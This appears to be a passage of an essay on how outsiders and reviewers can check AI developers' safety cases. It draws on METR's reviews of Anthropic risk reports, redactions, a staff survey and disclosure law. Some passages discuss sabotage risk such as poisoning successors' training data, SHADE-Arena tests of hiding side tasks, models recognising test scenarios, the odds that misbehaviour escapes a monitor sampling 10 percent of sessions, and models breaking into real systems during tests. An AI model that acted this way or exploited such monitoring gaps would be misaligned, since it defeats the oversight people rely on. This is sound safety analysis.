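Analysts with the same data can disagree even on a yes-or-no question. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had accepted or refused gambles, and asked whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. On five of the hypotheses, between 21 and 37 percent of the teams said yes, so a reader who saw only one team's report could easily have seen the minority answer. The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were much more alike than their verdicts. Much of the disagreement arose late in the analysis, when each team decided what counted as a significant result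 in a region.

The widest disagreement was over whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, asked 73 teams to test this using the same international surveys. The teams produced more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter of these showed a significant reduction in support, 17 percent a significant increase, and the rest no clear effect. The organisers recorded every analytical decision they could identify, but these decisions explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the results.

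A newer experiment suggests that how much analysts disagree depends on the question. In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould and colleagues gave 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists two unpublished datasets. On whether young blue tits grow less when they have more siblings, the estimates varied widely, but their average clearly pointed to less growth. On whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings, the average was close to zero, and about a third of the estimates were significant in one direction or the other.

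These experiments are good evidence that readers of a single competent analysis, such as one in a safety case, may not see how much its result depends on choices that other competent people would have made differently. They also weaken the claim that disagreement over a safety case must come from ignorance or bad faith. The brain-scan experiment is especially relevant because a safety case also requires turning continuous results into a verdict, such as whether a model is above or below a threshold.

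These experiments don't show that every answer was equally good. Some teams probably made mistakes, and the organisers may have picked questions they expected to be difficult. The experiments also concern estimates from data, whereas the deepest disputes about AI safety concern questions with little data to analyse. Seventy teams with the results of DeepMind's tests for stealth could disagree about how to score them, but that disagreement would not be evidence about whether a model needs stealth to do severe harm. Teams might disagree more about a premise like that because they would start with less in common, but nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a safety case.

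### Two premises in Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February has a section on automated research and development. The worry is that a model able to do research without people could help to bring about a catastrophe, for example by making AI or weapons advance much faster than before. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, and for its less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which comes down to this:

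1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research, and it isn't very close to doing so.
2. AI research is an "early proxy" for other fields, so a model that can't automate it can't yet automate dangerous research elsewhere.
3. If a model can't fully automate research in any key field, the risk from automated research is low for the time being.
4. So the risk from Opus 4.6 is low.

The evidence for the claim about Opus 4.6 itself came mainly from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The premises about the proxy and full automation instead concern how research and technology work in general.

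METR thought the proxy premise was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. AI research might well be among the first fields that AI takes over, because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, which require no physical work and give quick results. But research on cyberattacks might become easy to automate even sooner, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked. METR suggested comparing AI systems with human experts in each field, running randomised trials of how much AI helps the experts, or asking specialists who had tried to automate their own work. Such evidence could narrow the disagreement, but predicting full automation from today's partial help would still require an inference, and nobody has yet observed the order in which several fields become fully automated. METR did not investigate the premise in depth because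 it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

METR objected more directly to the premise about full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, AI research would not be fully automated. But METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers. "Low risk" therefore doesn't follow logically from "not fully automated", though whether the danger is real depends on how much a company would gain by automating everything except the choice of direction.

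People can disagree about that gain while accepting the same test results. Suppose that a share f of the time in a research project goes to work that AI makes k times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If AI makes 80% of the work on a research project 10 times as fast (f = 0.8, k = 10), the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. If it speeds up 40% of the work by the same factor (f = 0.4), the project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Readers who think researchers spend most of their time writing code will choose a high f, while those who think projects mainly wait for long experiments to finish, or for someone to have a good idea, will choose a low one. A model's test scores don't show which value is right, and f may change as researchers reorganise their work around AI.

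*Autonomy Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's approach, reports that version 3.1 of the company's safety policy sets the threshold at either a model that can replace its research staff at competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling. Anthropic and METR therefore agree that acceleration can matter even if people still do some of the work, but they could still disagree about how much acceleration there would be. According to the same summary, Anthropic holds that making researchers four times as productive would not double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company's next risk report described signs of acceleration in what its models could do in automated research.

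METR had confidential material from Anthropic, but anyone could have made these two objections, because both concern sentences that Anthropic had published. Even with the extra access, METR could not settle either one. The updated version of its review dropped an objection to a plain error, one misreported survey answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It kept the objections to both premises.

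METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of research. When an assumption is contested, it is sensible to look for support for the conclusion that doesn't depend on it. But the evidence from public use took months to accumulate, so it wasn't available to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

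### The use of exposing an assumption

A critic can arguably still help readers without settling an assumption. Readers who learn that a safety case's conclusion depends on an unproven premise about full automation can trust the conclusion less or ask for more evidence.

Public debate can improve safety even when it doesn't settle the disagreement, and nuclear power gives some support for this. Weinberg believed that public debate about reactor accidents had helped to make American reactors safer. The Soviet public had no automatic right to take part in such debates, and until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had no containment shells, because their engineers did not consider the kind of accident that would require them credible. Debate can also push engineers to make an assumption less important. Nobody settled the effect of small doses of radiation, but designers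 learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted amount or less, and at that level the exact relationship between dose and harm mattered much less. METR's advice to Anthropic has a similar purpose. It recommended tracking measures such as the efficiency of algorithms over time, which could reveal an acceleration early even if full automation were still far off.

Exposing an unproven assumption helps only if somebody has to respond. Weinberg thought the best way to handle trans-scientific questions, which can be stated in scientific terms but which science can't answer, was a formal hearing like those for reactor licences in the United States. Opponents of a reactor could question the applicant's experts in front of a board, which had to decide whether there was reasonable assurance of safety. The hearing couldn't answer the trans-scientific questions, but it ended with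 a decision that bound the applicant. Crowd review has no such board, so a developer can agree that a critic has found an unproven assumption, list it as a residual doubt, and release the model anyway.

A critic can also always find another assumption to expose, since every argument has some. Weinberg noticed that an unlikely accident began to seem plausible once people discussed it in public, and that American reactors had become loaded down with safety systems. He still thought the added emphasis on safety was worth having. But a developer that receives fifty objections of the form "you have not proved this" needs a way to tell which ones matter.

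Critics help most when they estimate how far the conclusion moves if the assumption is wrong. Herndon and colleagues could do this because they had a spreadsheet and could change one choice at a time. They found that averaging by country mattered a great deal while the New Zealand data were missing and very little once those data were restored. Anthropic makes its argument about automated research in words, with no calculation to rerun, so METR could say that the premises needed better support but not how much higher the risk would be if they were false.

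## Evidence the public cannot see

METR could object to Anthropic's premises about automated research because Anthropic had published them. A critic has a harder time when an argument relies on evidence she can't see, which can happen in four ways. A company may withhold evidence and mark the gap, for example by blacking out a paragraph. It may summarise evidence without showing it, such as by reporting a survey's average but not the answers. It may rely on something nobody wrote down, such as a conversation between engineers. Or it may not have noticed an important fact.

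When a paragraph is blacked out, readers can at least see that something is missing and where. When they are given a summary, they know there is evidence behind it but not how well the summary matches that evidence. They may see no sign of a fact that the company has overlooked.

### Five redactions that mattered little

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered eight ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the full text, and METR agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026).

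The public version had five redactions. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four of them and public safety for the fifth. METR found these labels mostly fair, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It thought publishing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, and that the redacted material had not greatly influenced its own conclusions.

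When a company marks a redaction, an outsider can check whether the argument still works without the passage, and can ask someone who has read it whether it matters. The outsider has to trust that person's answer, but that takes less trust than accepting the whole safety case would.

METR learned more from private correspondence, in which it asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which a model earns rewards during training, to see whether any encouraged the model to seek power. METR at first rated the lack of information about this scan a significant issue, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic privately described the results, some further scans and a human review. But Anthropic also revealed that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the environments. Its staff had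 done a basic check of these environments, which seemed no more worrying than the rest.

Anthropic also told METR about methodological flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than its published score suggested. METR therefore had reason to think the model slightly safer, but it also became slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A reader with only the sabotage report would not have known to make either adjustment.

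### Which objections needed private access

METR published two versions of its review, one for the text it received on 11 February and one for Anthropic's revision of 3 March. METR recommends the first version, which lists 26 objections, so we can count how many a reader of the public text could have raised.

Each bullet point in METR's list of disagreements counts below as one objection, sorted by the grounds METR gives. METR tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had informed its opinion, so an objection counts as open to the public if its entry mentions no private information from Anthropic.

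| Role of Anthropic's private information | Significant | Minor | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Changed the objection or supplied part of it | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Answered the objection | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 15 | 3 | 26 |

A careful reader could have raised all eight significant objections without help from Anthropic. One was that models can probably recognise artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them proves little. Another was that the report needed to state, as a premise, that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards.

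A public critic could also have raised some version of the other six objections. Private information changed three of them, which were about the environment scan, SHADE-Arena and the similarity between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor. METR withdrew the other three, which had begun as minor complaints about missing information, after Anthropic supplied that information. Private access therefore helped METR less in finding objections than in learning which ones had good answers. Without it, a public critic would have kept making three objections that Anthropic could already answer.

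In some ways, the count overstates how much the public can check. It includes objections that a reader could have raised, whether or not anyone would have. METR's reviewers are professionals, and some of their objections drew on METR's own unpublished tests, which the public wouldn't have. The list also omits any concern that a private answer resolved before METR wrote it down.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped nine of its 26 objections, including two significant ones. Eight of the nine required no private information, so outsiders could have raised them too, but Anthropic had no arrangement with outsiders that gave it a reason to reply.

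### Redactions that hid most of the evidence

The redactions mattered much more in November. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using internal measurements, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

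Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

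A reader who sees only a verdict can learn from it only as far as she trusts the person giving it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that progress has roughly doubled in speed. She also thinks METR would announce a doubling 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. She therefore gives the announcement a 60 percent chance overall, and hearing it raises her probability of a doubling to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 75 percent. She ends up at 75 percent however strong the hidden evidence is, and so does every other reader who starts with the same opinions. Adding readers doesn't help, because they all have the same single piece of information.

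Readers had some figures as well as a verdict. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That trend doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress within a year, but the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

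METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed about some of the questions. The experiments in which many teams analysed the same data suggest that other competent analysts might have reached different conclusions from this evidence, but the redactions prevented outsiders from analysing it.

Outsiders could not easily have rebuilt the evidence from public sources either. As thezvi pointed out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, the pace had not changed. He thought the scores of unreleased models, which METR published, made that reading untenable. The result didn't surprise him, because AI companies had been saying much the same thing. So an outsider could have guessed correctly, but the data that favoured that guess over the alternative were inside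 the company until a commissioned reviewer made some of them public.

### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was concerned about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

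If rapid progress is dangerous, it makes sense not to publish how to achieve it. But that information would also be very valuable to competitors, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have published it if only its profits had been at stake. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and that its redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The size of a speed-up seems less useful to a rival than its cause, though detailed figures might hint at the cause.

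Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the opposite case in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers would need to trust only their honesty, not their judgment on hard scientific questions. Outside scientists could then help set safety standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. She also argued that AI companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish.

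McCandlish and Cotra agree that competitors read these documents, but Cotra hopes competitors will copy the safety practices, while McCandlish fears they will copy the methods for going faster. Both could be right if a company can publish its safety practices without revealing those methods. Whether Anthropic could have done that in November depends on what the redacted passages contain. Cotra accepted that some redaction was unavoidable, and METR acknowledged that its November assessment had not met the standard of transparency about evidence.

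### Who controls the reviewer's text

Between March and November METR gained more access to Anthropic and more freedom to publish. The table compares the terms of three reviews.

| Review | What METR used | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and private answers | Redaction and a general veto | METR made the wording of one minor issue less revealing |
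| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and nothing else | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions, only minor edits after feedback |
| November 2026, research acceleration | A private report, internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called it relatively lightweight and said that Anthropic's feedback hadn't changed their conclusions. Anthropic had more power over this text than over the November assessment, yet it redacted nothing. One likely reason is that the reviewers had seen less. Evidence about research speed is also unusually valuable to rivals. A review with no redactions doesn't necessarily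 show the public more than a redacted one.

A veto can also keep the public from ever learning that a critical review existed. In March, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had not been published, people could have asked why.

The approach to transparency that METR set out in October 2026 allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right in November. Such disclosures let readers know which findings they can't check.

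Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms for some work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that six METR researchers have received company laptops and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can ask them to remove only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

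McCandlish said that the November assessment was separate from this arrangement. The new terms might not have made much more of its evidence public, since an explanation of why research has sped up could well include details of model architecture.

### What disclosure rules allow

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The state also receives summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

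The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the public less information. Signatories send full reports on their models to the EU's AI Office but publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards, and the code doesn't require them to mark what they omit. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell where a company has cut something from a European summary, though they can expect to see this in California.

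### Evidence that a company summarises

A safety document can have no redactions and still omit most of its evidence. Anthropic's February argument about automated research had no specific redactions for METR to assess. But METR observed that the argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and that the public saw only summaries of the results. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

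Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a public and a private version, so the public summary can be compared with the private material behind it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

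The public sentence agreed with the central estimate, so it wasn't exactly false, but "not yet" didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty followed a normal distribution centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the true factor would have about a 46 percent chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower this chance.

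The line mattered because Anthropic's safety threshold mentions a doubling of the pace of progress. METR read the private August version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. The review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

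Anthropic did disclose growing doubt in the public version. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident that the factor was below two, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. This gave outsiders a good reason to ask for the estimate and its range. Outsiders can always ask for the figures behind a summary, and they can compare the summary with the company's other documents, as METR did with two accounts of a staff survey. But if the company refuses the request and its documents agree with one another, outsiders have no way to discover that the summary is misleading.

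### Evidence nobody wrote down

Some evidence exists only in people's memories. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, it asked for more evidence than the drafts contained and received some in writing and some verbally. A spoken answer may be good evidence for the person who hears it, but unless someone records it, later reviewers can't examine it, and a rule requiring companies to keep unredacted documents doesn't cover it.

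Developers may also leave the standards they use to judge evidence unwritten. Anthropic argued that its tests had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, but METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would have counted as such evidence. The staff may have had a standard in mind, or they may have decided after seeing the results. Outsiders can't tell which, and might not be able to even if Anthropic disclosed every existing document.

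An outsider can still point out when a claim lacks a stated reason. Anthropic's February text claimed that poisoned training data "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on clean data. METR objected that Anthropic had not spelled out its reasoning and that the claim wasn't obviously true, then dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. Any reader could have seen that the reasoning was missing and asked for it. Such a request is easy to meet if the company has a good reason, so a refusal is some evidence that it doesn't.

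### Facts the developer has not noticed

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that the classifiers had not been screening some of its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

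If so, any assessment from those eleven months that assumed the filters covered all use of the models had a false premise that its authors believed. Publishing every document they had would not have revealed the error. The people who set up the contractors' access may have known that the filters were off, however, without realising that it mattered or without telling those who assessed the risk.

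The contractors were better placed than the public to notice the gap, since one of them might have seen the model answer a question it should have refused. Someone testing the public product would presumably have found the filters working. Outsiders can sometimes discover facts a developer has missed, but only about the parts of a system they can reach, and much of what a safety case covers happens inside the company.

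Developers also miss things because they check only a sample. METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 percent coverage to nearly 100 percent. Suppose that the monitor reads a random 10 percent of sessions and recognises every misdeed in them. A model that misbehaves in n sessions then escapes notice with probability

0.9^n

which is 59 percent for five sessions and 12 percent for 20. Rare misbehaviour could easily go unseen, and a safety case could then report in good faith that the monitor had found nothing. An outsider can't inspect the other sessions, but if the company publishes its coverage, she can do this calculation and ask how rare a problem the monitor would have caught.

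A reviewer's request for records sometimes leads a developer to find a fact it had missed. In 2026 Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material to share with METR. It found them because it had agreed to hand over its records, without METR having to spot anything, and it doesn't have to hand over those records to the public.

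## Expert judgment that nobody else can repeat

When an engineer calculates how much weight a bridge can carry, a colleague can repeat the calculation. If she looks at a crack and says the bridge will last another winter, she may be just as reliable, but her colleague has no steps to follow and may look at the same crack and disagree. A conclusion without such steps is an expert judgment. Disclosure doesn't solve this problem, because she can share every photograph of the crack and still be unable to explain how she reached her conclusion from them.

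Anthropic's safety documents from February 2026 show how often such judgments enter a safety case. The writers first have to choose which hazards to cover. In its risk report, Anthropic set aside radiological and nuclear weapons for now because it believed that a lack of materials, more than a lack of knowledge, stops people from making them. This is a sensible reason, but another team could accept it and still choose different hazards.

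The writers then have to weigh the evidence. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model to describe its abilities and risks, reports that it scored 60 percent on a set of unusual biology questions (Anthropic, 2026). People with doctorates in biology had scored 14 percent on some of the same questions. Anthropic still treated the result as a weak signal, because it was unclear what score would mean that a model could help to design a new weapon. Opus 4.6 also scored 0.613 on a suite of AI research tasks. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would be evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher. If the designer had chosen 0.62 instead, the same score would have counted as evidence that it could not.

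Judgment also determines how confident the writers say they are and whether they accept the remaining doubts. Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". Its staff had not agreed on a probability for the dangers of automated research. The company judged that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on which safeguards Opus 4.6 needed.

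### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Automated tests were no longer useful for this purpose because the model passed most of them. In one test of making code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up when run with experimental software around it. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold.

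Anthropic therefore asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model plan and act over many steps). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

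In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and its summary of the survey left out the follow-ups. METR then learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". This was Anthropic's interpretation of the reply, and it may be correct, but the summary presented it as the employee's own belief. METR (2026) rated this as a significant issue in its original review and suggested saying instead that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-ups and that one did not answer directly.

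The survey would have been weak evidence even with an accurate summary, because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 45 percent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic has a partial defence. The survey was about replacing one junior researcher, while the danger comes from a model that can do nearly everything researchers do. Full automation is harder, so its probability could be much lower than the 45 percent chance of replacing a junior researcher. But the survey didn't measure how much lower, so estimating that requires another judgment.

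The choice of participants involved judgment too. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, who know them well but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This time the company deliberately included other staff, while acknowledging that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it. The sample was also small. If a tenth of all the researchers believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them with probability

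0.9^16 ≈ 0.19

or about one time in five.

METR's original review contained nine objections. Two concerned the disputed premises about full automation and about AI research as an early proxy for other fields. The other seven concerned the survey:

| Objection to the survey | METR's rating | What a critic needed to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Public documents |
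| The lowest answer covers everything from 0 to 50 percent | Significant | The questionnaire |
| The summary counts a missing answer as a no | Significant | Anthropic's private account of the follow-ups |
| Contacting only the five who gave worrying answers could bias the result | Minor | Public documents |
| Sixteen responses are too few | Minor | Public documents |
| The survey's title and wording may encourage reassuring answers | Minor | The questionnaire |
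| The report omits that the question assumed only "modest" scaffolding | Minor | The questionnaire |

A careful reader of the public documents could have raised three of the seven objections. She could also have guessed at the one about the range of answers, because Anthropic had said publicly that the question concerned a probability above 50 percent. The public was worse off here than with Anthropic's sabotage report, where METR needed no private information for any of its significant objections. Anthropic could easily fix some of this by publishing the blank questionnaire, which seems unlikely to help a competitor. Readers could then see, for example, that one of its tables asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", wording that could nudge people towards a reassuring answer. But they still couldn't see how staff reached their answers.

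Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and because months of public use had been uneventful. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient.

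An outsider can check for public reports of automated research more easily than she can check an employee's opinion. But METR also had to judge how much a few months without such reports prove, and it gave no rule for that. Another reviewer could accept all of METR's facts and think they justified "low" but not "very low".

### How well reviewers find bad reasoning

Experts who can't explain how they find faults in an argument might still be reliable reviewers if they usually found the same ones. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported a small relevant study in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They collected eight publicly available safety arguments from industry and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The first supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe. The second concerned a radioactive waste store in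 a Swiss clay formation, and the third concerned a unified European air traffic management system. Both air traffic arguments were preliminary.

Two of the researchers read the arguments independently, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and noted why. They then compared their notes and agreed on which complaints were justified. The number that both reviewers found follows from the other figures:

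| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unified air traffic management | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The table leaves out one complaint that reviewer A made about the waste store and that both reviewers later rejected.

The two reviewers found almost the same number of fallacies, but they agreed on only 8 of the 45. Part of the difference came from how they counted one bad inference that appears 15 times in the argument about vertical distance. Reviewer A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest, while reviewer B marked them all. But even if this inference counts only once, the total falls to 31 and the number found by both falls to 5, so the overlap is still about a sixth. Each reviewer also found two ambiguous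 passages in that argument, but not the same two.

Many of the fallacies are easy to see once somebody has pointed them out. The argument about vertical distance included the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four statements offered in support could show only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, not that the specifications were good. Both reviewers also noticed that the case for unified air traffic management did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

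Many of these flaws seem more like bugs in a program than differences of judgment, because they were hard to notice but the reviewers could agree afterwards on what counted as a fallacy. This is only weak evidence, since there were just two reviewers and they were colleagues. Neither was reviewing as a specialist in air traffic or geology, so the study doesn't show how well such specialists would have done. Reviewer A had more training in logic and found more kinds of fallacy, which suggests that the right kind of expertise may help.

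A computer would not have found these flaws by checking the logic. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon found that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in the study was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the form of the argument alone. In his example, a program is told that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and it concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The deduction is valid, and only a reader who knows that "bank" has two meanings will see what went wrong.

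Graydon also pointed out that agreement between assessors proves less than disagreement does. If they rate the same evidence very differently, at least some of them must be wrong, but if their ratings are close, they may all be right or may all have made the same mistake.

The safety case for the waste store said that the choice of uncertain scenarios to analyse "remains a matter of expert judgment" and described how a panel of experts had considered them. Greenwell and colleagues recommended also listing some of the scenarios the panel had rejected, with its reasons. Another panel might still choose differently, but a critic could then dispute a particular exclusion instead of asking whether the experts had thought of everything.

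### When every reviewer expects the system to be safe

Reviewers can make the same mistake because of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) noted that earlier research had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. He tested experimentally whether the notation engineers use to write an argument influences its structure.

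Goal Structuring Notation is a common way to diagram how smaller claims and evidence support a main claim. The software company BlackBerry QNX wrote that there was "some evidence" that this notation leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. But an analyst can do the same in ordinary prose, so changing the notation may not help much. A more direct remedy is to ask the reviewer to show that the argument fails.

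*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that if people treat a safety case as paperwork, they are likely to write it after the fact, when they are prone to look only for support.

In September 2006, for example, a British military aircraft called the Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, a team at the Ministry of Defence had overseen the work, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review of 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

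All three organisations had qualified engineers and much better access than the public. But Nimrod is better evidence of careless work than of the limits of expert judgment. The Nimrod safety case left many of the hazards it listed open or unclassified, and a reviewer could have seen this without specialist knowledge of aircraft fires. An outsider with no stake in finishing the project might have been more willing to point this out, if she could have obtained the document.

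One accident also can't show whether safety cases do more good than harm. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little serious research on the method's value. The main study they identified relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were mostly detailed anecdotes. They considered confirmation bias a credible objection but thought the poor evidence did not show that the method fails.

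### Turning confidence into a number

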